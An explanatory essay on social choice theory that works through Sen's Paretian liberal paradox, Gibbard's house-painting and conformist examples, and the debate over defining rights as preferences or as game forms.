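# Separate Control and Inefficient Outcomes: Can Binding Contracts Restore Efficiency?

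## What does it mean to control a domain, and when is a joint outcome inefficient?

Under separate control, each of several agents alone decides some part of the world, called its domain, such as the colour of its own house. Economists and philosophers study such arrangements because choices that make sense within each domain can together produce an outcome that every agent likes less than another available outcome. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule for collective choice can both guarantee people this kind of control and always respect their unanimous preferences. A common reply is that the agents could reach the outcome they all prefer by signing a binding contract.

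An example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows the problem plainly. In its usual telling, Alice and Bob are neighbours. Alice likes blue and hates red; Bob likes green and hates yellow. They also dislike each other so much that each would put up with a hated colour at home if the other had to do the same. Each gets 1 point for having the colour they like and 2 points if their neighbour has the colour that neighbour hates. Alice's score comes first in each cell below.

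| | Bob paints green | Bob paints yellow |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice paints blue** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Alice paints red** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Left to themselves, Alice paints blue, Bob paints green, and each scores 1. Had they painted red and yellow, each would have scored 2.

The same inefficiency can arise without ill will. In Gibbard's own 1974 version, as retold in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (Suzumura 2007), two men each choose white or yellow for their bedroom walls. Mr A likes white and wants Mr B to have white too, while Mr B likes yellow and wants Mr A to have yellow. If each chooses freely, A gets white walls and B gets yellow, but both would prefer that A had yellow and B had white. Both versions involve a meddlesome preference, a preference about what happens in someone else's domain, that outweighs the agent's preference about its own.

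### Control without preferences

We can describe Alice's control over her house without mentioning her preferences. Suzumura, following Gibbard, writes an outcome as a list $(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $x_0$ covers the impersonal features of the world and $x_i$ covers the personal features of agent $i$. Agent $i$'s domain is $x_i$. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) similarly gives each agent her own world and defines the large world as the product of these. An agent's actions change only her own world. Because the large world is a product, every combination is possible, so Alice's choice of blue never stops Bob from choosing green. The same paper points out that Sen's original example lacks this independence, because it involves a book that at most one of two people can read.

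A game form specifies what each player may choose and the outcome of each combination of choices. In the open-access textbook *Game Theory*, Bonanno (2015) calls this a "game-frame" and distinguishes it from a game, which also includes each player's ranking of the outcomes. In the textbook's example, Sarah and Steven each choose Split or Steal to decide who gets \$100,000. If both choose Split, each gets half. If only one chooses Steal, that player gets everything, and if both do, neither gets anything. These same rules produce different games depending on Sarah's preferences. If she cares only about her own money, Steal is never worse for her and sometimes better. If she is fair-minded and wishes Steven well, Split is better whatever he does.

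Control therefore depends only on the game form, while inefficiency also depends on preferences. A list of permitted colours is not enough to show that blue and green is an inefficient outcome.

A preference ordering here is complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C). From best to worst, Alice ranks the outcomes (blue, yellow), (red, yellow), (blue, green), (red, green). Her scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 record only this ranking, so any four numbers in the same order would serve. Bonanno warns that scores of 10 and 5 do not mean that the first outcome is twice as good as the second, since 100 and −25 would record the same preference.

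### Why the neighbours end up at (1, 1)

An outcome is Pareto-inefficient when another available outcome is better for at least one agent and worse for none; otherwise it is Pareto-efficient. The only inefficient outcome in the table is (blue, green), which is worse for both neighbours than (red, yellow). Pareto efficiency does not take fairness into account. The outcome (blue, yellow) is efficient even though Bob scores 0, because every other outcome is worse for Alice.

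The neighbours reach the one bad cell because each has a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the other does. If Bob paints green, Alice scores 1 with blue and 0 with red. If Bob paints yellow, she scores 3 with blue and 2 with red. Blue wins by a point either way, and the same arithmetic recommends green to Bob. Blue and green is consequently also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. (Dominant strategies always form a Nash equilibrium when everyone has one, but many games have an equilibrium and no dominant strategies.)

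This makes the painting game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent has a dominant strategy but all do worse when all follow it than when all do the opposite. The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* writes the payoff ordering as $T > R > P > S$, where $T$ is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, $R$ the reward for joint cooperation, $P$ the punishment for joint defection and $S$ the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. For Alice and Bob these are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The definition doesn't compare one player's payoffs with the other's, so they need not be equal.

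Suppose the neighbours agree to paint red and yellow, but nothing binds them to the agreement. Alice gains a point by painting blue, whether she expects Bob to keep his word or break it. Bonanno observes that players in this position would obviously make a binding agreement if they could, and that noncooperative game theory assumes they cannot.

The prisoner's dilemma and Sen's paradox overlap, but according to the University of Georgia's lecture slides *Prisoners’ dilemma*, neither is a special case of the other.

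Economists would describe the neighbours' trouble as an externality. Volokh (2008), in *Externalities*, notes that no definition is universally accepted and uses Harvey Rosen's, in which one party's activity directly affects another's welfare outside the market mechanism. When Alice paints blue instead of red, Bob loses 2 points and cannot charge her for the loss. This externality is unusual because, unlike factory smoke, Alice's wall affects Bob only through the sight of it. The Pareto test still counts his loss, because the test is based on people's preferences, whatever they are.

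### How large the stakes must be

The scores 1 and 2 are one case of a general pattern. Agent $i$'s own stake, $a_i > 0$, is the value it gets from painting the colour it likes. Its stake in the other's choice, $b_i \geq 0$, is the value it gets if its neighbour switches to the colour agent $i$ wants to see there. An agent "keeps" if it paints its own liked colour.

| | Bob keeps | Bob switches |
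|---|---|---|
| **Alice keeps** | $a_A,\ a_B$ | $a_A + b_A,\ 0$ |
| **Alice switches** | $0,\ a_B + b_B$ | $b_A,\ b_B$ |

Keeping beats switching by $a_i$ in every case, so both keep. If both switched instead, Alice would go from $a_A$ to $b_A$ and Bob from $a_B$ to $b_B$. Without payments, then, the double switch helps both only if

$$b_A > a_A \quad \text{and} \quad b_B > a_B.$$

No other cell would make both agents better off, because an agent that switches alone loses its own stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same table for equal players, with $m$ for $b$ and $t$ for $a$, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever $m > t > 0$.

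So an externality alone does not make the outcome inefficient. If Alice minds Bob's green house less than she enjoys her own blue one, she would refuse the double switch, and the outcome is efficient. For it to be inefficient, each neighbour has to care about the colour of the other's house more than about the colour of their own. Campbell and Kelly (1997), in *Sen’s Theorem and Externalities*, have a similar result for larger groups. When outcomes combine separate personal choices, the clash between liberty and the Pareto principle depends on a special cycle of externalities, and it disappears if the people can be numbered so that concern about others' actions runs in only one direction. Saari and Petron (2006) showed that every agent with a decisive say in such a clash suffers at least one "strong" negative externality. Piggins and Salerno (2016), in *Sen cycles and externalities*, later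 found that this holds only when nobody is indifferent between outcomes.

If the agents can pay each other, each house can be considered separately by comparing one agent's loss with the other's gain. Let $a$ and $b$ now be the most money an agent would pay for each thing. If Alice switches, she loses $a_A$ and Bob gains $b_B$. Her switch is worth making whenever $b_B > a_A$, because any payment from Bob to Alice between those two sums leaves both better off. Likewise, Bob's switch is worth making whenever $b_A > a_B$.

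Bonanno applies the same reasoning to a public project that would bring one resident a net gain of \$13 and cost another \$15. Carrying it out would be inefficient, because the second resident could pay the first \$14 to drop it, and each would be \$1 better off than if the project went ahead.

The two tests can give different results. Let Alice have $a_A = 1$ and $b_A = 4$, and let Bob have $a_B = 2$ and $b_B = 0$, so that Bob does not care what colour Alice's house is. With blue and green they score 1 and 2. If both switched colours they would score 4 and 0, which Bob would refuse, so blue and green is efficient without payments. It is inefficient with payments, because Alice can keep her blue house and pay Bob 3 to paint his yellow. That leaves her with $1 + 4 - 3 = 2$ and him with 3, so each is better off by 1.

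Both tests are valid, but they differ over which outcomes count as available. The second test includes outcomes in which people pay each other, so a combination of colours that is efficient under the first test may be inefficient under the second. The first test requires knowing only how each person ranks the outcomes, while the second requires knowing how much each would pay, which depends partly on how much money they have.

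The disagreement is limited, because if the double switch helps both without payments, then $b_A + b_B > a_A + a_B$, and at least one of the two switches must also pass the payment test. The other may fail it, as Bob's does when $a_A = 1$, $b_A = 3$, $a_B = 4$ and $b_B = 5$. With these stakes, the double switch raises Alice's payoff from 1 to 3 and Bob's from 4 to 5, but both do better if only Alice repaints and Bob pays her 3.5, which leaves her with 3.5 and him with 5.5.

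Taking turns can partly substitute for payments. Suppose that scores add up over the years, and that Alice's house is red for a share $p$ of the time and Bob's is yellow for a share $q$. Alice gains if $q\,b_A > p\,a_A$, and Bob gains if $p\,b_B > q\,a_B$. Shares that satisfy both conditions exist exactly when $b_A b_B > a_A a_B$, which is weaker than requiring $b > a$ for each neighbour. This condition fails if Bob does not care about Alice's house, and then only a payment will persuade him.

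### Miscoordination and pure conflict

Two agents can also miss a better outcome because neither trusts the other to go along, even if neither wants to cheat. The standard model is the stag hunt. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Stag-stag and hare-hare are both Nash equilibria. Both hunters prefer the first, but hare is the safer choice for a hunter who is unsure of the other.

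Alice and Bob would be in that position if keeping while the neighbour switched were worth 1 instead of 3, perhaps because whoever kept would feel ashamed. Red and yellow would then be an equilibrium too, and an ordinary promise might be enough to reach it. It would also be enough for one of them to go first, because once Alice had painted red, Bob would score 2 with yellow and 1 with green. In the original game he would score 2 with yellow and 3 with green, so Alice would only lose a point by going first. The table of stakes rules out miscoordination, because keeping is worth $a_i$ more than switching whatever the neighbour does.

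In a pure conflict, no outcome is better for both players than another. Bonanno illustrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each show a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. In a version with houses, Bob and Alice each choose white or grey paint, and Bob wants the colours to match while Alice wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would like to repaint, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Yet every outcome is Pareto-efficient, and no contract about colours alone could please both. Payments can change this case too. If different colours are worth \$10 to Alice and matching ones \$6 to Bob, she could pay him \$8 to accept a mismatch, and both would prefer that to a match. If the two sums are equal, no payment can make both better off.

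## Why can personal control and the Pareto principle conflict?

In the painting game, one particular set of preferences led two neighbours to an outcome they both disliked. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, asked more generally whether any procedure for choosing outcomes could protect people's control over private matters and also respect their unanimous preferences, whatever those preferences were. He began with the complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If someone wants pink walls and most of the community would like them white, society should still permit pink. Whether people sleep on their back or their belly is likewise their own affair, even if a majority cares about it. Sen's theorem requires only an extremely weak form of this idea.

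The theorem is about collective choice rules. Such a rule takes everyone's ranking of the outcomes and, from any set of available outcomes, selects at least one. No collective choice rule satisfies all three of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of complete and transitive rankings. ("Domain" here means the range of preferences that the rule accepts, not an agent's private matters.)
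- The Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers one available outcome to another, the rule does not select the other.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two agents are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. If a decisive agent strictly prefers x to y, the rule does not select y when x is available, and the same holds with x and y swapped.

Minimal liberalism asks for very little. Two people need one protected pair each, and everybody else can have none.

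An outcome x *beats* another outcome y if the rule cannot select y when x is available. If every outcome in a set is beaten by another outcome in the set, the rule cannot select any of them.

### Prude, Lewd and one book

Sen's example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

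| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Prude would dislike reading the book, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy having Prude read it even more. Each is decisive over whether he reads the book or nobody does.

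1. Prude prefers that nobody reads the book to reading it himself, so "nobody reads" beats "Prude reads".
2. Lewd prefers reading the book to leaving it unread, so "Lewd reads" beats "nobody reads".
3. Both prefer that Prude reads it rather than Lewd, so "Prude reads" beats "Lewd reads".

Each outcome loses to another, so the rule cannot select any of them. Both men's rankings are transitive, so neither man is irrational. The circle appears only when the rule combines part of Prude's ranking, part of Lewd's and a part they share.

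Dropping any one of the three steps leaves exactly one outcome. If we drop the Pareto principle, Lewd reads the book. If we drop Lewd's right, nobody does, and if we drop Prude's right, Prude does. Suzumura points out that the proof works even with one-directional rights, where Prude has only a right to refuse the book and Lewd has only a right to read it.

### Two rights with no outcome in common

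The conflict can arise even when the two agents' rights have no outcome in common, unlike Prude's and Lewd's rights, which both involve "nobody reads". Julian Blau's "two meddlers" case, which Suzumura retells, has four outcomes. Agent 1 is decisive over x and y and ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z from best to worst. Agent 2 is decisive over z and w and ranks them y, z, w, x.

| Whose preference counts | Preference | Outcome that loses |
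|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | x over y | y |
| Agent 2 alone | z over w | w |
| Both agents | w over x | x |
| Both agents | y over z | z |

Again nothing is left.

These two examples almost complete the proof of the theorem. Two protected pairs can have one outcome in common, as in the book example, or none, as here. If both agents are instead decisive over the same pair, each outcome beats the other when they disagree about it. If the society has more members, we can give the others rankings that agree with the preferences the two agents share in the example. The rule has to work for every combination of rankings, so we only need to find one where it fails.

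### Rights over a whole domain

Minimal liberalism does not require a protected pair to concern a private matter. Alice could be decisive over two colours for Bob's house under this condition. In 1974 Gibbard instead defined rights over personal domains, and proved two further impossibility results.

His first result gives each agent the final say over every pair of outcomes that differ only in that agent's own domain. These rights can clash with each other before the Pareto principle comes in at all. The white and grey houses are an example, with Bob as the conformist, who wants them to match, and Alice as the non-conformist. With Alice's colour written first:

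- (grey, white) beats (white, white), by Alice's right;
- (grey, grey) beats (grey, white), by Bob's right;
- (white, grey) beats (grey, grey), by Alice's right;
- (white, white) beats (white, grey), by Bob's right.

The four steps lead back to their starting point, and none of them uses a shared preference. In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron derive the same kind of loop from a two-player game whose only equilibrium has both players choosing at random.

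An obvious reply is that Alice's view is really about how her walls compare with Bob's, not about her walls themselves. Gibbard's second result therefore protects only unconditional preferences, those in which an agent prefers one feature of its own domain to another whatever the others do. The conformist and the non-conformist have no unconditional preferences about colour, so their loop disappears.

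The original neighbours do have such preferences, because each has a dominant strategy. Alice's right therefore eliminates (red, yellow) and (red, green), and Bob's eliminates (blue, yellow). That leaves only (blue, green), which the Pareto principle rules out because both neighbours prefer (red, yellow).

Suzumura's proof of this result uses the same rankings, with letters in place of colours, but needs only a weaker version of the Pareto principle. His version lets the rule select an outcome that everyone likes less than another, provided it also selects the better one, so a rule that always selects every available outcome would satisfy it. No rule that respects the neighbours' rights can satisfy even this version, because those rights have already eliminated (red, yellow).

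Unconditional rights alone never form a loop. Each step from an outcome to one that beats it changes one agent's colour to one that agent prefers. Returning to the start would require changing some agent's colour back, against that agent's unconditional preference. The Pareto principle can close the loop because it compares outcomes that differ in both agents' colours.

Of Gibbard's two results, only the clash that arises without the Pareto principle is clearly a stronger version of Sen's. For the other, Suzumura quotes Gibbard's comparison that Sen's condition gives a person an unqualified say over one pair of alternatives, while Gibbard's gives a qualified say over many. Neither condition includes the other. Gibbard went on to propose that agents should sometimes waive their rights.

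### What coherence secures

The conformist case fails because the rights together form a critical loop, a concept that Suzumura credits to Farrell. A critical loop is a chain of outcomes that returns to its start without visiting any other outcome twice. At each step, some agent is decisive over the pair of outcomes, but no single agent is decisive at every step. A set of rights is coherent if it contains no critical loop.

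Farrell and Gibbard showed that incoherent rights conflict with unrestricted domain even without the Pareto principle. If the rights form a loop, we can have the agent who controls each step prefer the next outcome to the current one, so every outcome in the loop loses to the next one. Coherent rights avoid this conflict because, for any combination of the agents' rankings, some ranking of all the outcomes agrees with every agent's preferences over its own protected pairs. A rule that selects the top outcome in that ranking respects everyone's rights.

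Coherent rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle. Prude's and Lewd's rights are coherent because no one is decisive between "Prude reads" and "Lewd reads", and the two meddlers' rights are also coherent. In both cases, unanimous preferences add the steps that complete a cycle.

When rights are supposed to describe control over a domain, making them coherent also weakens that control. With two houses and two colours, the four protected pairs form a critical loop, and removing any one pair would break it. If we removed Bob's right to decide between (grey, white) and (grey, grey), for example, the remaining rights would be coherent, but Bob would control the colour of his house only when Alice's was white.

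Sen concluded that one should not apply the Pareto principle without considering the motives behind people's preferences. In 1976 he proved that, when the rights are coherent, a suitable rule exists if at least one person asks society to disregard any of their own preferences that conflict with other people's rights. One such person is enough because the Pareto principle applies only when preferences are unanimous. In the book case, Lewd gets the book whichever of the two men makes this request.

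### Meddlesome preferences

Blau found in 1975 that Sen's conflict requires meddlesome preferences. In his sense, an agent is meddlesome if it opposes the other agent's choice more strongly than it cares about its own. Agent 1 ranks the outcomes w, x, y, z from best to worst, and its own pair is x and y. Both fall between w and z in its ranking, so its preference for w over z is stronger than its preference for x over y. Agent 1 therefore minds agent 2's choice of z over w more than it minds losing x.

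For two agents with separate pairs, we can check Blau's finding directly. A loop that used only one agent's right and the shared preferences would follow that agent's own ranking, which is impossible because the ranking is transitive. The loop therefore needs both rights. Suppose that x beats y by agent 1's right and z beats w by agent 2's. To close the loop, both agents must prefer y to z and w to x. Agent 1 must then rank the outcomes w, x, y, z, and agent 2 must rank them y, z, w, x. These are the two meddlers' rankings. Since no other rankings produce the loop, one tolerant agent is enough to prevent the conflict.

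The word "meddlesome" suggests a busybody, which is misleading. Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) retells an example of Gibbard's in which a woman can marry her favourite suitor, marry his rival, or stay single. She ranks the options in that order. Her favourite would like everyone to stay single, but would sooner marry her than see her marry the rival. The rival doesn't mind what happens. The woman has the right to choose between the rival and staying single, and her favourite has the right to choose between marrying her and staying single. The two rights together lead to her marrying the rival, although she and her favourite would both prefer to marry each other. (Since the rival is indifferent, the example needs a stricter Pareto principle, which rejects an outcome if another is better for someone and worse for nobody.)

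By Blau's test the woman is a meddler, because she cares more about whether her favourite refuses her than about whether she marries his rival or stays single. But nobody would call her nosy for wanting to marry him. The test identifies people whose interests depend on each other's choices, which can happen without spite or prudishness.

### The cycles as strong externalities

Saari and Petron focus on the people affected by the use of a right rather than the person who holds it. When a decisive agent chooses x over y, the choice imposes a "strong" negative externality on anyone who ranks y above x with at least one other outcome in between. Lewd imposes such an externality on Prude by reading the book instead of leaving it unread, because Prude ranks "Prude reads" between those two outcomes.

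Their explanation of the theorem begins with agents whose preferences form a loop. Suppose Prude and Lewd both preferred "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", "Lewd reads" to "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" to "Prude reads". The Pareto principle alone would then produce the same loop in the social preference. If Prude is decisive over whether he reads the book or nobody does, Lewd's opinion about this pair no longer matters. We can therefore reverse it, which gives Lewd an ordinary ranking, from best to worst: Prude reads, Lewd reads, nobody reads. Lewd's right likewise lets us reverse Prude's opinion about "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads", which gives Prude the ranking nobody reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads.

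These are Sen's original rankings. A rule may use only the same information from them as from the circular preferences, so it produces the same loop. On this account, minimal liberalism discards the evidence that the agents' preferences are transitive.

The construction also shows where the strong externalities come from. Swapping two adjacent outcomes in a ranking gives another ranking, so if reversing a single pair turns a circle into a ranking, at least one other outcome must lie between the two in that ranking.

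Saari and Petron claim that every agent suffers a strong negative externality in every loop, but this is too broad because their proof overlooks agents who disagree with the loop at several steps. For example, three agents might rank three outcomes, from best to worst, as a, c, b; b, a, c; and c, b, a. If the first is decisive over a and b, the second over b and c, and the third over c and a, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Whenever an agent opposes one of these steps, the two outcomes are adjacent in its ranking, so none of the externalities is strong.

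The claim does hold for the conflict that Sen described. Suppose a loop includes a unanimous preference and nobody is indifferent between outcomes. Each agent whose right contributes to the loop then agrees with at least two steps, the one based on its own right and the unanimous one. The agent must therefore oppose at least one step between two outcomes that have another outcome between them in its ranking.

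Saari and Petron propose suspending a right whenever using it would impose a strong negative externality on somebody. This removes the loops when rights are coherent and preferences are strict. They compare the proposal to noise laws, which limit how loudly people may play music in public, and to shirt colour, which is a private matter except where certain colours signal support for a rival gang.

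In Sen's own example, the remedy removes both Prude's right and Lewd's right, and nothing then stops the rule from making Prude read a book he wants nobody to read. Whether an objection counts as "strong" also depends on which outcomes are listed, so adding an outcome that nobody would choose can turn a weak objection into a strong one. A noise law protects people from something they hear, whereas Prude objects to what Lewd does in private. Saari and Petron read Mill's protected circle around each person as excluding acts that strongly harm others, but someone who denies that disapproval is a harm will accept the mathematics and still reject the remedy.

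When agents face the same decisions repeatedly, one who suffers a strong externality can retaliate in kind. The threat of retaliation may lead both to show restraint if they care enough about the future. This does not work when one side cannot retaliate, as with non-smokers in restaurants in the 1980s.

### Agents who describe the world differently

In all of these examples, the agents agree about what the outcomes are and differ only in how they rank them. *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World* (Chung 2018) drops this assumption. It gives each person a perspective as well as a preference ordering, and people with different perspectives can see the same outcome differently. For instance, Alice might describe a blue wall as the colour of her house, while Bob describes it as the view from his garden. They could agree completely that people should control their own property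 and still disagree about whose domain the wall belongs to.

Chung's results suggest that this extra flexibility does not soften the paradox. As perspectives become more diverse, it can quickly become impossible to make a social choice that is consistent with everyone's basic rights. *Diversity and rights* argues, more optimistically, that such disagreements can probably be resolved consistently if rights are defined properly.

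### How often does the conflict occur?

Sen's theorem shows that personal control and the Pareto principle can conflict, but not how often they do. Unrestricted domain requires a rule to work for every combination of preferences, so a single failure is enough for the proof, however rare it is. Counting the combinations in the small examples gives some idea of how rare the failures are. The table assumes that two agents have strict rankings and that all outcomes are available.

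| Rights | Possible combinations of rankings | Combinations that leave nothing to select |
|---|---|---|
| Prude and Lewd, with the Pareto principle | 36 | 2 |
| Two separate pairs, with the Pareto principle | 576 | 4 |
| Two houses, unconditional preferences only, with the Pareto principle | 576 | 4 |
| Two houses, every pair in one's own domain, without the Pareto principle | 576 | 72 |

When two people each control a separate pair of outcomes, their rights conflict with the Pareto principle in fewer than 1% of the possible combinations of preferences. In all the others, a rule could satisfy Sen's conditions by choosing an outcome that neither a personal right nor a unanimous preference rules out. If each person instead has rights over every pair in their own domain, those rights conflict with each other in one combination out of eight, even without the Pareto principle.

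These counts of possibilities don't estimate how often real people end up in such a conflict, because actual preferences are not spread evenly over all the rankings. The conflict never occurs among neighbours who take no interest in each other's walls, but it may be normal among neighbours who are feuding. A larger group could make the conflict more or less common, because more people with rights can form more loops but unanimity becomes harder to reach.

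Saari and Petron note that people make personal decisions every day without causing this kind of conflict. Mapping Ignorance, by contrast, argues that many social problems exist because some people want to do things that others consider bad, so it would be utopian to expect meddlesome preferences to go away. Both observations are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how often the conflict occurs.

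The theorem describes the failure of a rule that has to treat people's rights as judgments about which of two outcomes is better. It does not imply that people with conflicting preferences are unable to reach an outcome, since Alice and Bob can still paint their houses blue and green. One can also doubt whether a right to paint a house is such a judgment.

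## Does the conflict depend on how rights are defined?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick denied that a right over a private matter is a judgment about outcomes. In his example, which Suzumura quotes, Nozick has the right to live in New York or in Massachusetts. If he chooses Massachusetts, he fixes one feature of the world and rules out the outcomes in which he lives in New York before society ranks anything. Any number of people can use such rights at once because each person fixes a different feature.

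The economist Peter Bernholz argued in the same year that libertarians let people decide aspects of an outcome, but not how society ranks whole outcomes. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, Sugden (1985) names Nozick, Bernholz, Peter Gärdenfors, Isaac Levi and himself as critics who think Sen's theorem rests on a misleading characterization of liberty.

Sen's condition defines Alice's right over the color of her house in terms of her preferences. If she prefers blue to red, all else equal, society must not choose red when blue is available. The critics instead define the right by what she does, so the house is blue if she paints it blue. The two definitions usually agree because people tend to choose what they prefer, but they can lead to different outcomes when Alice does not know what Bob will do.

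### The two-shirt example

*Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), which Suzumura wrote with Wulf Gaertner and Prasanta Pattanaik, contains such a case. In it, Gibbard's conformist and non-conformist each have a white shirt and a blue one, and neither knows the other's preferences or choice. The table gives each person's ranking of the four outcomes, with the conformist's first.

| | Non-conformist wears white | Non-conformist wears blue |
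|---|---|---|
| **Conformist wears white** | 1st, 3rd | 4th, 2nd |
| **Conformist wears blue** | 3rd, 1st | 2nd, 4th |

Suppose each person chooses the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad. The conformist could get his fourth choice if he wears white, but he gets at least his third if he wears blue, so he wears blue. By the same reasoning, the non-conformist wears white. The conformist then gets his third choice, and the non-conformist gets her first.

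Suppose the conformist is decisive, in Sen's sense, over the two outcomes in which she wears white. He would rather match her, so society must not choose "blue and white" while "white and white" is available. The result therefore breaches his right, even though nobody stopped him from putting on the white shirt.

The authors call this problem A. Making him decisive over the other pair, in which she wears blue, does not avoid it, because swapping the colours in both rankings produces the same breach there. The assumption that both people play safe doesn't matter much either. The authors say they could adjust the example to fit any other rule for choosing under uncertainty.

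Problem B arises if he is decisive over both pairs, as one would expect of a right to choose one's own shirt. Since he prefers to match whatever she wears, society may then choose only outcomes in which the shirts match. He cannot rule out both mismatches by choosing his own shirt, because wearing blue rules out only the two outcomes in which he wears white, and wearing white rules out only the two in which he wears blue. Sen's kind of right therefore gives him a say over the combination of shirts, which goes beyond the usual meaning of a right to choose his own.

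If the non-conformist has the same rights, she can rule out both matching outcomes, which leaves society nothing to choose. This is Gibbard's clash between rights, labeled problem C in the paper. Someone can complain of a violation whatever happens, even though both people dress as they please.

All three problems arise because wearing a given shirt can lead to either of two outcomes. If the non-conformist owned only a white shirt and the conformist knew it, his choice of shirt would determine the outcome, and Sen's condition would fit. The condition would fail again if he wrongly believed that she also owned a blue one. More generally, the authors conclude that preferences over outcomes can describe a right to choose only if the features of the outcome that the choice leaves open do not affect which option the person prefers.

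### Rights as game forms

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura propose defining rights with a game form. They credit the idea to Gärdenfors, who described rights by the sets of outcomes to which a person or group can restrict the result, and to Sugden, who used game forms explicitly. Their definition does not refer to anyone's preferences. It says that a system of rights specifies which strategies are admissible for each person. People may choose any of their own admissible strategies, and others must not choose inadmissible ones.

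They give the example of a party, where the host may invite a guest or not. The guest has two admissible strategies, which are to stay at home in any case or to go if invited. Extracting an invitation at gunpoint is not admissible. One could also include armed entry as a possible strategy and make prison the outcome, so the consequences of an action can be part of a right too. They acknowledge that a game form alone does not make something a right. The same mathematics could describe a feud between two mafia families, with murder and arson as the strategies.

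The definition also covers rights that give their holder nothing to choose. A condition based on preferences does not fit these rights, because they apply regardless of what their holder wants. A right not to be arrested without a warrant restricts what the state may do even if the person would like to be arrested. Likewise, the state would violate a man's rights by executing him for his religion, even if he wanted to be martyred.

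Sen offered decisiveness as a necessary condition for a right, not a complete definition, so it can leave some things out without being wrong. The shirt example is a stronger objection because the condition fails there even though each person is entirely free to choose.

Gibbard's clash does not arise when rights are defined by game forms. Whatever admissible strategies people choose, the game form yields an outcome, and everyone has exercised their rights. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1997) develops axioms for game forms that faithfully represent how a society distributes power and let its members exercise their rights simultaneously.

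Dowding and van Hees (2003) argue in *The Construction of Rights* that rights are not compossible (jointly exercisable) in any interesting sense, even on the game-theoretic account. A bus journey illustrates one reason for this view. Two people can always both exercise a right to travel if there is a free seat, but only because the condition about the seat excludes the case in which they would conflict.

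### Sen's replies

Sen defended his approach in 1983 by arguing that a person's liberty depends on how the outcome compares with what they would have chosen, whether or not they do the choosing. For example, a Hindu may have a right to cremation with Hindu rites, but he cannot direct his own funeral. Other people respect his right by doing what he would have chosen.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura find this argument against direct control very convincing. They answer it by allowing someone else to choose on the person's behalf, in line with the choice the person would have made. This reply weakens their position, because we can't judge whether the relatives have respected the dead man's right without knowing what he would have wanted. Their account therefore depends again on a fact much like a preference.

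Sen also recognised that how an outcome comes about can matter. Suppose someone who would always choose vegetarian food receives a vegetarian meal without being offered anything else. The result satisfies Sen's condition, but the diner has lost a choice.

Sugden replied in 1985 that Sen's defence fails and that the theorem still rests on a misleading account of liberty. The examples do not fully support either man, because a test based only on preferences or only on free choice gets one of them wrong. At the funeral, the man does nothing but gets what he would have chosen, and it seems right to say that his relatives have respected his wishes and his right. The conformist chooses freely and regrets the result, and it seems wrong to say that anyone has violated his right.

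Whether an account of rights concerns outcomes or actions is a separate question from whether it depends on preferences, though the two are easy to confuse. The would-be martyr, for example, has a right against a particular outcome, his execution, and he has that right even though he wants to be executed.

In another reply, in 1992, Sen pointed out that somebody has to decide which strategies are admissible, a question Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura had set aside. He warned against being "too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'" and argued that the connection with social choice becomes plain once we ask why a game form has the content it does. Suzumura and Yoshihara quote this reply in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (2006) and give an example that supports it.

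A smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment. The smoker's first choice is to smoke with the other passenger gone, his second is to smoke with her there, and his last is to go without smoking. The non-smoker's first choice is to stay in clean air, her second is to leave while he smokes, and her last is to sit in the smoke. If the railway company lets him smoke freely, he smokes and she leaves. If he needs her permission, she refuses and he goes without.

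Both sets of rules are proper game forms, and the company has to choose between them. It could hardly do so without considering what will happen in the compartment. The Pareto principle does not help it choose, because each outcome is somebody's favourite and therefore efficient.

### The inefficiency remains

The game-form definition doesn't change the result for Alice and Bob. Their painting table was already a game form with preferences added, and blue and green are still their dominant strategies. Sen's description of rights also works well here, because Alice prefers blue whatever Bob does, so choosing it freely gives her what Sen's condition would protect.

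In the shirt example, the outcome violates Sen's condition but is efficient because it is the non-conformist's favourite. Doubts about Sen's definition arise when people's best choices depend on what others do. In the painting game, each neighbour's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does, yet the outcome is still bad for both.

Suzumura makes the same point by giving Prude and Lewd a copy of the book each, which avoids the objection that a single copy ties their choices together.

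| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude reads** | 4th, 1st | 2nd, 2nd |
| **Prude does not read** | 3rd, 3rd | 1st, 4th |

Prude does better by leaving his copy unread whatever Lewd does, and Lewd does better by reading his. Both end up with their third choice, although both would prefer that Prude read and Lewd did not.

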